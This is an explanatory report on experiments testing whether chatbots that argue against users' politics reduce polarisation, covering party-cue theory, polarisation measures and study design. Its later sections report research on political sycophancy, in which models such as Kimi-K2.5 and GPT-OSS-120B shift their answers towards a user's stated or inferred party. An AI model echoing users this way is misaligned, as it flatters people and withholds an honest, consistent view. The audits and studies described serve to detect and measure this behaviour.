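# Do chatbots that argue against a user's politics reduce polarisation, or do partisan cues decide the result?

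## Counterarguing chatbots, polarisation and partisan cues

A counterarguing chatbot has instructions to argue against whatever position its user has stated. Psychologists and political scientists have tested such chatbots, mostly in experiments on American adults in 2025 and 2026, to find out whether they can bring political camps closer together. A default chatbot, such as ChatGPT in everyday use, has no instructions to persuade or disagree.

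In an invented example, a user writes that the country needs stricter gun laws, starting with a week's wait for every buyer. The chatbot replies that a week is a long time for someone whose violent ex-partner has just found their new address, and that the wait falls on people who obey the law anyway. If the user had opposed stricter laws, the chatbot would have argued that a week's wait barely inconveniences a hunter and may outlast the worst days of a suicidal crisis. After a few messages each way, the user again answers survey questions about gun laws.

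Partisan cues, meaning any information that links a person, a message or a source to a party, can spoil this exchange at either end. At the chatbot's end, suppose the user mentions having knocked on doors for a Democratic candidate, and the replies drift towards agreeing that a week's wait is sensible. This is echoing, a model's shift towards the views the user has stated or seems to hold, which the research literature calls political sycophancy. A chatbot that echoes the user never delivers the counterargument. According to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, the details that a chatbot stores about its user over a long conversation can make it more likely to agree with that user or mirror their views.

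Even if a chatbot follows its instructions and never mentions a party, the user may think its argument is what Republicans always say. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, call many issues "party-branded", so that a person's position on guns, for example, already hints at how they vote. The user may then respond to the party and ignore the argument. Evidence from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* supports this concern. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a short warning of bias against the user's party cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%.

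Two different problems could be called "mirroring", and they need very different tests. The chatbot may echo the user, which a researcher can detect by reading what the chatbot wrote. The conversation may also reflect the party conflict outside it, with users suspicious of the chatbot. That suspicion doesn't show in the chatbot's words, so the researcher has to change what users believe about the source and see whether they respond differently.

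### Kinds of polarisation, and how a chatbot experiment works

Researchers use "issue polarisation" to mean either how far people's policy positions are from the middle of a scale or how far they are from each other. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, measure distance from the middle. On their 11-point scale, a person at either extreme scores five and a person at the centre scores zero. The partisan gap is the difference between the average positions of the two parties' supporters.

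Affective polarisation is how much warmer people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the two parties' supporters are, whatever the true distance. Either can change without the other, and without a change in a person's own opinions. A Democrat might leave a conversation with the same opinion on gun laws, yet think better of Republicans, or believe that they stand closer to her than she had supposed.

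Less polarisation is not always better. Hruschka and Appel point out that conflict can grow because a marginalised group is demanding equal rights, and that nudging people towards the midpoint between a racist position and its opposite has no merit. They therefore kept to topics such as gun regulation, energy policy and the federal budget.

These chatbots run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word based on their training data (Fortune, 2026). The same model can therefore argue for or against gun regulation, depending on the text it receives. Part of that text is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or researcher writes and the user does not see. A counterarguing chatbot is usually an ordinary model whose system prompt includes instructions to disagree.

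Researchers use randomised survey experiments to test how the chatbot affects people. Participants answer questions, are randomly assigned to a type of conversation, and answer again afterwards. In the experiments by Hruschka and Appel, some participants argued with a chatbot about the political issue on which they held their most extreme view, while others chatted with one about firefighters. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a later difference in their opinions comes from the conversation. One limit of the design is that participants had to send at least six messages before they could continue the survey, whereas a user at home can stop after one.

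### Party cues and motivated reasoning

Older research on persuasion between humans gives a reason to expect a chatbot's arguments to have little effect. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen gave politically committed students a made-up newspaper report about a welfare plan. One version of the plan was lavish by American standards, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance, food stamps and job training. The other paid $250 a month and ended permanently after 18 months. The report also stated that either 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

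The students' ratings followed their party's position. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated a plan 5.46 on average if Democrats backed it and 3.15 if Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 with Democratic backing. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's ratings. The students said the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government had shaped their opinion, and ranked the views of the typical Democrat or Republican as the least important influence.

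This striking result came from 72 students whom Cohen had selected for their strong views. The reports also quoted politicians of both parties, so a student who learned the party's position also got a reason for it. Cohen expected the effect to shrink on issues such as abortion and capital punishment, whose moral meaning people have already settled. Gun regulation is probably another such issue. Because voters already know the gun debate, they should learn less from a party's endorsement than they would with an unfamiliar welfare plan, but they will also recognise an argument about guns as one party's argument almost at once.

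Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, review the main theories of how people process arguments. In John Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model, people receive messages from political elites, accept some of them, and answer surveys from whatever considerations come to mind. People who pay little attention to politics never receive most messages, and people who pay a lot of attention know enough to resist those that contradict their views, so only those in between both hear new arguments and accept them. A chatbot would change this pattern by delivering arguments to people who would otherwise never hear them, but it would not weaken well-informed people's resistance.

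Milton Lodge and Charles Taber argue that people make a snap judgement from feelings already attached to a topic or a group, and that the conscious thinking that follows mostly justifies it. This is a form of motivated reasoning. People want to be accurate, but they also want to reach a particular conclusion, and when the second desire is stronger they bend new evidence to fit. A supporter of gun laws who read an argument against them would look for reasons why the laws are right. This may even leave the supporter more convinced than before, an effect called backlash.

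### Parallel persuasion

Coppock (2021) offers a rival, more hopeful expectation. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, he argues from a large set of randomised experiments that people move a little in the direction of the information they receive, and that people who disagree at the outset move by about the same amount. For example, an argument for immigration slightly raises support among both its opponents and its supporters. Coppock calls this persuasion in parallel because the two groups trace parallel lines on a graph, though the lines remain far apart. He does not claim that it holds for every message from every source.

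Coppock thinks the most likely reasons why the two camps' opinions start so far apart are party cues and the different information that reaches each camp. Everyone accepts that cues move opinion, so the dispute is only over whether a cue also stops an argument from working.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether knowing a party leader's position makes partisans less receptive to arguments against it. In September 2021 they asked more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden about five policy issues each, from a pool of 24. Before answering, participants saw their party leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither. In an example from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, some Trump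 voters read that waterboarding rarely yields reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump had endorsed it.

The leaders' positions moved people, often by more than the arguments did. But the arguments moved people by a similar amount whether or not they also saw the leader's position, so the two effects added up. Suppose a leader's position pushes someone 0.4 points one way and an argument pushes them 0.2 points the other. A person who sees both ends up 0.2 points further from the argument's side than someone who saw neither. The argument has halved the effect of the leader's position, even though an observer would conclude that it had failed.

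In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly repeated the original analysis and got the same results. This evidence on whether cues block arguments outweighs Cohen's evidence from a single welfare proposal because it covers many more people and issues. Two newer experiments are consistent with this. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) found that information about a policy weakens the influence of party cues, while effortful thinking by itself does not. A chatbot that supplies facts might therefore do more good than one that only asks people to reflect.

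Two gaps keep this evidence from applying to chatbots. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) reports the researchers' caveat that the leaders' positions came without the justifications and talking points that partisan media normally attach. More importantly, participants learned where their own leader stood but were not told that the argument came from the other side, which is what a suspicious user believes about a chatbot's argument.

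### The evidence on backlash

Researchers reported backlash before there were theories to explain it. In 1944 Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues described "boomerangs", American voters who resented what they read or heard and moved the opposite way. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime, and students on both sides reported becoming surer of their original view. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler described a "backfire effect" in 2010, after corrections to mock news articles about weapons in Iraq and stem cell research appeared to strengthen some readers' misperceptions. *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, published by Christopher Bail and colleagues in 2018, based the conclusion in its title on a study of Twitter. Twitter users normally see who wrote an opposing view, however,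 so they encounter the argument and the partisan cue together.

Later attempts to find backlash mostly failed. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of the Nyhan and Reifler design on a range of issues, and the backfire effect appeared in one. Guess and Coppock went looking for it where theory made it most likely. They define it by comparing what the same person would think with and without the information:

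$$\tau_i = Y_i(\text{information}) - Y_i(\text{no information})$$

Here $Y_i$ is person $i$'s support for a policy. A person has backlashed if $\tau_i$ is negative when the information favours the policy, or positive when the information is unfavourable. Nobody can observe one person in both conditions, so the researchers compared the averages of randomly assigned groups, separately for prior supporters and opponents of the policy.

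For their gun-control experiment, they questioned 2,122 people from a nationally representative sample less than three weeks after the Orlando mass shooting of June 2016. Participants saw graphs linking gun laws to fewer deaths and assaults, graphs showing the opposite, or no graphs. Neither supporters nor opponents of gun control moved against the evidence, but they did not move far towards it either. On an index of gun attitudes, the overall averages were 0.06 after the favourable graphs, 0.00 after the unfavourable ones and −0.03 with no graphs, each with a standard error of 0.04.

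Their minimum-wage experiment shifted opinion more clearly. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, the full dose of favourable information raised support for an increase by 0.86 scale points among opponents and 0.29 among people already in favour. Unfavourable information lowered support by 0.56 points among those in favour and did not change it among opponents. People changed their views most when the information challenged them, which is nearly the opposite of backlash.

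The average can still show mild persuasion when most people move a little towards an argument and a few move away from it. Guess and Coppock concede that their method can demonstrate backlash but cannot rule it out. *Confronting Core Issues* describes one exception, an experiment in which GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote arguments against the positions that participants cared about most. Attitudes polarised only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

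### What each account predicts for a chatbot

Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means the strictest gun laws, Democrats average 8 and Republicans average 3. Suppose also that persuasion runs in parallel, so a conversation moves people in both parties half a point towards the position the chatbot argues for. A chatbot that makes the case for stricter laws to everybody moves the averages to 8.5 and 3.5, leaving the partisan gap at 5. A counterarguing chatbot gives most Democrats the case against stricter laws and most Republicans the case for them, which moves the averages to 7.5 and 3.5 and shrinks the gap to 4. The hope that these chatbots can reduce polarisation rests on this effect, which doesn't require anyone to be unusually open to opposing arguments.

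If motivated reasoning dominates, users hear the other party and argue back. The averages stay at 8 and 3 or, with backlash, move to about 8.5 and 2.5. The same words should then work far better from a chatbot that seems to belong to the user's own party. If cues and arguments add up, as Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found for party leaders, a party label may shift opinion by itself but should not change the argument's effect. Researchers can tell these accounts apart by giving chatbots party labels and keeping the arguments constant. The chatbot must disagree with the user, because otherwise there is no counterargument and the experiment tests neither account.

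Parallel persuasion is a claim about policy opinions and does not cover warmth. A user could soften their view on waiting periods and still resent the source of the argument. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, disagreeing chatbots left people with less extreme attitudes, but people judged those chatbots to be highly biased.

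## Measuring whether polarisation has fallen

The same survey answers can show polarisation falling on one reasonable measure but not on another. An appendix to *SimPol* (2026), a simulation of political beliefs in European countries, lists nine ways to measure polarisation on a single opinion scale and treats them as complementary. In *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) placed 1.14 million people on common scales. They found that countries' rankings for how widely opinions spread had almost no relation to their rankings for how far opinions cluster into two camps, or for how closely people's positions on separate issues go together.

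### Measures of opinion

In the formulas below, $x_i$ is person $i$'s answer on the 0-to-10 gun-law scale. The simplest measure is that person's distance from the midpoint:

$$d_i = |x_i - 5|$$

Researchers average how far answers are from the midpoint of 5, before and after the conversation, and check whether the average has fallen. This distance ignores direction, so answers of 2 and 8 both score 3, and someone who changes sides by moving from 6 to 4 scores 1 both times. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, counted such people separately and found that they were only 0.5% of participants.

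Kim and colleagues count any movement away from a person's starting side as moderation, even when the person crosses the midpoint. On their scale from 0 to 100, someone who goes from 60 to 30 has moderated by 30 points. If extremity is measured as distance from the midpoint, the same person has become 10 points more extreme.

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average of the whole sample, $\bar{x}$:

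$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

The standard deviation needs neither a midpoint nor party labels, so it can include people who support no party. But it can fall while opinion consolidates into opposing blocs. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) raises this objection to variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose half the Democrats are at 7 and half at 9, while half the Republicans are at 2 and half at 4. If everyone moves to their party's average, the standard deviation falls from about 2.7 to 2.5, although the country now has two blocs instead of four smaller groups. The standard deviation also counts careless answers as disagreement. In Ibrahim and colleagues' data, measurement error accounted for 35 to 40% of the raw variance within countries.

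The formula for the partisan gap uses only the two parties' averages:

$$G = |\bar{x}_D - \bar{x}_R|$$

This is the most direct measure of whether the parties' supporters have come closer, but it leaves out independents and doesn't show how much the parties' views overlap. It also requires everyone to answer the same question. Kim and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with a summary of their own opinion, which suits a study where people choose their own issues but provides no common scale for comparing Democrats with Republicans.

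Suppose every Democrat starts at 8 and every Republican at 3, with equal numbers of each. The table gives the three measures after each of three different conversations.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | Standard deviation | Average distance from midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Everyone moves up by 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Each camp moves 1 towards the other | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
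| Each camp moves 1 away from the other | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

All three measures give the same result when the camps move towards or away from each other. They give different results when everyone moves up by 1, as would happen if a chatbot argued for stricter laws and persuaded everybody. The partisan gap is still 5 and the standard deviation is unchanged, but Democrats are now 4 points from the midpoint instead of 3, and Republicans 1 point instead of 2. A researcher using distance from the midpoint would report that the chatbot had increased polarisation if they studied only Democrats, and reduced it if they studied only Republicans.

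The average distance from the midpoint stays at 2.5 only because the camps are the same size. In a sample that is 60% Democratic, it rises from 2.6 to 2.8, and in one that is 60% Republican, it falls from 2.4 to 2.2. The chatbot had the same effect on each party in both samples, so whether polarisation appears to rise or fall depends on whom the researchers recruited. Reporting each party's average alongside the partisan gap would avoid this confusion.

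Measures of polarisation can also give different results in actual chatbot experiments. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) calculated the standard deviation and the partisan gap before and after people talked to a chatbot. The standard deviation rose slightly, though not clearly more than in the control group, and the partisan gap hardly changed.

Any measure of distance from a centre depends on where the researcher puts the centre. *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (Ginzburg, 2025) illustrates this with American surveys in which people placed themselves on a scale from left (0) to right (10). Between 2008 and 2012 the variance fell by 0.52%, and the share of people between 4 and 6 rose from 48.4% to 50.4%. Both figures suggest that the country became slightly less polarised. Ginzburg's measure lets the researcher choose the central point, and it rises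 as people move away from that point on either side. By this measure, polarisation fell around points left of centre and rose around points right of centre, and the two changes largely cancelled out in the variance.

### Measures of feeling and perception

To measure affective polarisation, researchers usually ask people to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtract:

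$$A_i = T_i^{\text{own}} - T_i^{\text{other}}$$

Before the conversations in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the average difference between participants' ratings of their own party and the other party was 47.5 degrees. This difference can shrink because people warm to the other party or because they cool towards their own, so a fall isn't necessarily good news. If someone rates their own party 80 and the other 30, the difference is 50, and a 10-degree change in either rating can bring it down to 40. When a chatbot that presented itself as a member of the participant's own party disagreed with them, the difference shrank by about 3 degrees, mostly because people felt less warmly towards their own side.

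*Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* (Bankert and Zingher, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by using only people's evaluations of the other party. It compares three common measures in a survey of 1,003 Americans: the thermometer, ratings of traits such as untrustworthiness, and social distance, meaning reluctance to mix with the other side socially or at work. Thermometer and trait ratings correlated at 0.62, but social distance correlated with each of them at less than 0.30. The average partisan rated the other side at only 24 degrees on the thermometer, yet showed much less desire to avoid its members. A chatbot that raises thermometer ratings may therefore do little to change whom people would accept as a colleague or friend.

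Hruschka and Appel instead used the thermometer to ask how participants felt about a person who would disagree with them on the issue under discussion, and did not subtract a rating of the participant's own side. Participants also judged how selfish, hypocritical, mean, open-minded, intelligent and empathetic such a person would be. These questions suit a conversation about one issue, but a gun-control supporter can grow fonder of opponents of gun control without growing fonder of Republicans. A 3-degree change in this study is therefore not equivalent to a 3-degree change in Kim and colleagues' study.

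Researchers calculate perceived polarisation separately for each person:

$$P_i = |p_i^{D} - p_i^{R}|$$

Here $p_i^{D}$ is where person $i$ thinks Democrats stand and $p_i^{R}$ is where they think Republicans stand. In the example above, where the true gap is 5, a Democrat who places the parties at 9 and 1 perceives a gap of 8. A conversation that lowers her estimate to 6 makes it more accurate, but one that lowers it to 2 leaves her as wrong as before, because she now underestimates the gap by 3. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare perceptions with the parties' measured positions. This is especially important when a chatbot plays a party supporter, because it could shrink the perceived gap by misrepresenting that party.

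### How the choice of issue can imitate persuasion

Hruschka and Appel picked each participant's most extreme issue out of four, which leaves the chatbot plenty of room to moderate people but also means that answers will tend to become less extreme without any persuasion. Survey answers vary from one occasion to the next because people misread a question, click carelessly or feel differently that day. A person's most extreme answer is likely to be more extreme than their usual opinion, so their next answer on that issue will on average be closer to their usual opinion, an effect called regression to the mean.

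Take someone whose settled opinion is 3 points from the midpoint on all four issues. Suppose that each answer lands either 1 point too far out or 1 point too far in, with equal probability. At least one of the four answers will land at 4 in 15 cases out of 16, so the distance on the most extreme issue averages

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\times 4 + \tfrac{1}{16}\times 2 = 3.875$$

When the person answers that question again, the expected distance is 3, so their apparent extremity drops by almost 0.9 points even though they have not changed their mind.

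The published averages suggest that something similar happened in Hruschka and Appel's second experiment. Across all participants, the distance from the midpoint fell by 0.63 points. The two counterarguing chatbots reduced it by about 0.3 points more than the conversation about firefighters did, a difference of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. For both figures to be right, people who talked only about firefighters must also have become roughly 0.4 points less extreme. So perhaps half of the change among people who argued with the chatbot had nothing to do with its arguments.

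This does not undermine the experiment's result, because the researchers compared the groups with each other. The control group's answers regress as much as everyone else's, so the comparison removes that part of the change. Before-and-after figures can mislead when there is no suitable control group. Walter excluded people who started at the midpoint, so the remaining participants' answers will drift inwards a little on their own. The first of Walter's two experiments had a control group to account for this drift. The second compared a chatbot with human persuaders and a written text. Everyone in that comparison received persuasion, so the before-and-after changes may include some regression to the mean.

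### What the control group talks about

A control group can account for regression to the mean and still leave doubt about what caused the remaining difference. The firefighter conversation rules out the explanation that any pleasant chat with an AI makes people more moderate. Hewitt and colleagues used a chat about travel for a similar reason. Half of their topics concerned rules for chatbots, and using a chatbot might itself have changed people's opinions about those rules.

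But someone who chats about firefighters or travel does not spend several minutes thinking about gun laws. If the group that discussed gun laws becomes more moderate, the cause could be the chatbot's arguments or just the effort of explaining an opinion. Walter therefore gave the control group a chatbot that discussed the same political issue without arguing against the participant. This isolates the effect of the arguments better, as long as the control conversation doesn't change people's opinions. But Walter instructed the control chatbot to make people more confident in their opinions, which may have widened the difference between the groups.

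Kim and colleagues compared their other chatbots with one that belonged to the participant's own party and agreed with them. They reasoned that most political talk takes place between like-minded people. This is a sensible baseline for asking what would happen if a chatbot that disagrees with users replaced one that agrees. But without a neutral conversation for comparison, the study can't show whether the chatbot that disagreed reduced polarisation or the one that agreed increased it.

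### Guessing the aim, dropping out and following up

A participant who states an opinion, hears arguments against it and then gets the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to see, and some will answer accordingly. Between the conversation and the second set of questions, Walter asked people to briefly describe their favourite holiday, but this probably distracts them more than it hides the study's purpose.

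Kim and colleagues argue that participants guessing a study's purpose is a smaller problem when every group does the same kind of task. All their participants talked politics with a partisan chatbot, so they could have distorted the comparison only by guessing which version the researchers expected to work best and adjusting their answers to match. They also cite evidence that telling participants an experiment's purpose barely changes its results. Their first argument is weaker for an experiment with a firefighter control, because people in that group have no reason to suspect that anyone wants them to moderate their views on guns.

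Dropout can also make polarisation appear to fall. Suppose a chatbot changes nobody's mind but irritates the most committed Democrats, a fifth of the party's participants, who score 10 while the rest score 7.5. The Democratic average is 8. If the irritated fifth quit, it falls to 7.5 and the partisan gap shrinks from 5 to 4.5. Comparing each person's answers before and after would expose this error. It would still miss people whose views moved away from the chatbot's position in response to its arguments, if they quit before reporting the change.

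Follow-up surveys are especially prone to dropout. Walter got 70.1% of participants back after about a month, and Kim and colleagues got 82% back after at least four weeks. Kim and colleagues found no clear difference in dropout between their four groups, and no sign that it varied by party, race, sex or level of education. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because stubborn users could leave one chatbot's group at the same rate as bored users leave another's.

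Both research teams disguised the follow-up as an unrelated study. Walter contacted people from a different researcher account, changed the survey's header, layout and colours, and added filler questions to hide the question about Ukraine. People who do not connect the two surveys have no reason to please the researchers or stay consistent with an earlier answer. An effect that still appears in such a survey is therefore much better evidence of a changed opinion than one measured straight after the conversation.

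Most of the effects Kim and colleagues found had disappeared by the follow-up, which makes them harder to interpret. The researchers accept that the original changes may have been real but brief, or may have been responses to the situation. They treat their immediate results as upper limits on any lasting change.

### Whether less polarisation is better

On all these measures, a lower number counts as an improvement. Kreiss and McGregor (2023) reject that assumption in *A review and provocation*, arguing that groups who demand equality often cause polarisation because they threaten the status of groups in power. The civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter both provoked a backlash from white Americans, and both, in their view, moved the country towards a democracy that includes all races. In the less polarised past that researchers look back to, southern states were under authoritarian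 white rule, which both parties generally upheld.

Kreiss and McGregor also criticise the measures themselves. A feeling thermometer records how coldly people regard the other side, but not what that side stands for. It would register the same hostility whether a racial justice activist was rating white supremacists or the other way round. Kreiss and McGregor ask whether it is bad for democracy if citizens dislike a party that acts illiberally. They would rather judge each side by its commitment to political equality and democratic rules, but they accept that polarisation becomes dangerous when it destroys tolerance for legitimate opponents or faith in free elections.

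Hruschka and Appel cite this argument as a reason for restricting their issues. The restriction deals with the strongest form of the objection, since a compromise on the federal budget deprives nobody of equal rights. But it also limits what the experiments can show, because a chatbot that moderates opinions on energy policy may do nothing to reduce the conflicts over race and equality that Kreiss and McGregor consider central to American polarisation. The researchers would not want a chatbot to moderate opinions on those issues.

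Even when the issues are restricted, the midpoint is not necessarily a good place to end up, because it depends on how the researchers word the two ends of the scale. On a gun-law scale, 5 is a fairly strict policy if 10 means banning all private guns, but a lax one if 10 means background checks for every buyer. In Walter's first experiment, the midpoint was keeping American support for Ukraine at its current level, so the chatbot was arguing for existing policy. Once the government changed that policy, the same answer would have meant a different level of support.

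Walter concedes that people who agree on the value of depolarisation disagree about its target. Walter argues that the midpoint is at least a neutral reference point. It was also the most popular answer before the exclusions, which makes it a less eccentric target but does not show that it is the better policy. Measuring the partisan gap avoids the need for a midpoint, but two parties converging on a bad policy would still count as a success. Hewitt and colleagues instead use as their standard the opinions that people reach in deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens studies balanced material and discusses it with each other and with experts.

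## Checking whether the chatbot disagrees or echoes the user

Researchers can credit counterarguments with reducing polarisation only if the chatbot made them. The transcript shows whether it did, but a single transcript can't show whether the chatbot adjusted the strength of its objections to the user's party. For example, it might give a Democrat a mild objection to stricter gun laws but give a Republican with the same opinion a much stronger one.

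### Where echoing comes from

Once a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, think it plausible that this training reinforces echoing the user.

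Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, produced the effect deliberately. They trained three small models on a balanced mixture of Democratic and Republican feedback, simulated from survey data, with each example labelled by the user's party. They then put 160 new questions to each model, once for a Democrat and once for a Republican. Mistral-7B's answers differed by party on about 19 to 24% of the questions and Qwen2.5-1.5B's on only 3 to 4%, while the results for GPT-OSS-20B varied with the format of the prompt. The researchers trained each model only once, and companies' training data may look different. The experiment shows that training on users' approval can make a model echo them, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT learned to echo users this way.

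It also casts doubt on whether combining both parties' feedback solves the problem. In another experiment, the same researchers trained one copy of a model mostly on Democrats' feedback and another mostly on Republicans', and the two copies gave different answers to 31.9% of questions. Pooling the feedback cut that share to 3.8%. But Mistral-7B was trained on a balanced pool and still answered the two parties differently, because the training examples showed which party each user belonged to.

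A model can only echo politics that it can detect. Users may state their party or opinion, or hint at it through their choice of words, such as "illegal immigrants" rather than "undocumented migrants". Memory is a less visible source of these cues. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), ChatGPT condenses a user's earlier conversations and uses them to tailor later answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. With memory switched off, a chatbot often still has access to the user's full name and general location.

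*PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in language models, counts adjusting an answer to the user as a failure only when the right answer should not depend on the user's beliefs or characteristics. A chatbot can reasonably discuss soybeans when a soybean farmer asks about tariffs, but it is echoing if its answer becomes more favourable to the tariffs because the farmer votes Republican. Memory may also make a chatbot more agreeable in general. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports more deferential wording for every simulated user when memory was on, although its instructions also told the model to act as the user's friend.

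### How an audit detects it

An audit puts the same question to a chatbot several times and changes only what the chatbot knows about the user. Let $S_0$ be the political slant of the answer to an unknown user, and $S_c$ the slant after a cue $c$, such as a party or an opinion. The shift is

$$\Delta_c = S_c - S_0$$

A chatbot whose answers shift towards the user's side is echoing the user. But a chatbot can agree with a user without shifting, so a tester needs to look at the answers themselves as well as how much they change. The table shows positions three invented chatbots might take on the gun-law scale, where Democrats average 8 and Republicans 3.

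| | Unknown user | Democrat | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a fixed position | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Chatbot that echoes | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Chatbot that argues back | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The chatbot with a fixed position doesn't adapt its answers to the user, but most Democrats would still hear something close to their own opinion from it. An audit would correctly find no echoing, even though the chatbot would be useless for challenging them.

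Chatbots rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so auditors repeat each question to see how much the answers vary by chance. Extra text can also change an answer whatever its topic, so auditors also need a placebo. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) compares stored memories of the user's party, or of an occupation that leans towards one party, with a memory that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. If the houseplant memory changed the answers as much as the party memory did, the political content would not be the cause.

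Early tests mostly gave models a short description of a person. In 2024 Maximilian Bleick and colleagues reported that chatbots adapted their answers to the personas of German voters and politicians, and called this an echo chamber effect. GermanPartiesQA (Jan Batzner and colleagues, 2025) separated prompts that describe the user ("I am") from prompts that assign the model a role ("You are"). Only the first kind can reveal echoing, because a model that plays a conservative on request is following instructions.

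### What a model infers about the person asking

Researchers who give language models political questionnaires usually find that the models lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the questionnaire itself was a cue. In April 2026 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of political questions and collected 30,990 responses. Their main comparison used the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most.

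With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77% of these questions, depending on the model. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14 and 43%. When the user was instead a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93%. On the researchers' main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers, the shift towards the conservative was eight times the shift towards the progressive. The difference is smaller in percentage points, with the share falling by 28 to 62 points for the conservative and rising by 10 to 17 for the progressive. Part of this difference must be a ceiling effect, since answers that already resemble Democrats' have little room to move closer.

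The researchers then took 30 of the most partisan questions and asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no information about that person, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, close to the 87% for a declared progressive and far above the 19% for a declared conservative. When the models were asked who was probably posing the questions, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. A left-leaning score may therefore partly measure how a model answers someone it has classed as a left-leaning academic.

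The conservative prompt is ambiguous, however. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as a request for a conservative Republican's view, in which case the models were following an instruction, not echoing the user. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of this almost certainly happened. They argue that it cannot be the whole explanation, because the models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80 across the six models), whereas a model with firm political leanings should move less. This argument is weak, because if every model simply gave the standard conservative answer on request, those that started furthest left would also move furthest. The question about what the asker wants to hear is better evidence, because the models favoured the Democratic answer there without any partisan instruction. Even so, a model's account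 of its own behaviour can differ from what drives it.

Whichever explanation is right, an audit that gives the models no information about the user would make them seem likely to disagree with Republicans. Most of that disagreement disappears once the user mentions being a conservative Republican.

### Stated identity and stated opinion

Someone who argues with a chatbot about gun laws has to state an opinion but may never mention a party. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two cues separately. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas with the help of GPT-4.1 and turned each into a short news event with evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air quality standards bring a 22% increase in renewable energy projects and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. Thirteen models gave an opinion on each event in up to 200 words.

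The models received the event alone or with a description of the user's political type, a first-person argument that revealed nothing about the user's identity, or both. The types came from a Pew classification of Americans into nine groups, from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three language models, two of which were also among the 13 being tested, scored the slant of each response from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

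When the user had expressed no opinion on the event, all 13 models still shifted towards the politics that the user's type suggested. Most also shifted towards a stated opinion, but the models that shifted more in response to identity generally shifted less in response to opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Fu and colleagues summarise each model's sensitivity as the difference between its average scores for right-leaning and left-leaning cues. For Llama-3.3-70B this was 4.6 points for identity and 10.3 for opinion, and for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B it was 4.0 and 8.3. For Kimi-K2.5 it was 15.8 for identity and −5.2 for opinion, meaning that the model moved away from what the user had argued.

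A tester who only typed in opinions might therefore conclude that Kimi-K2.5 argues back without being told to. It stopped doing so once the researchers added a user identity. Right-leaning arguments from users with a known political type moved its answers up to 9.3 points to the right. The user's identity affected both Kimi-K2.5's and GPT-OSS-120B's answers more than the user's argument did. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for the left-leaning side, Kimi-K2.5 still moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8.

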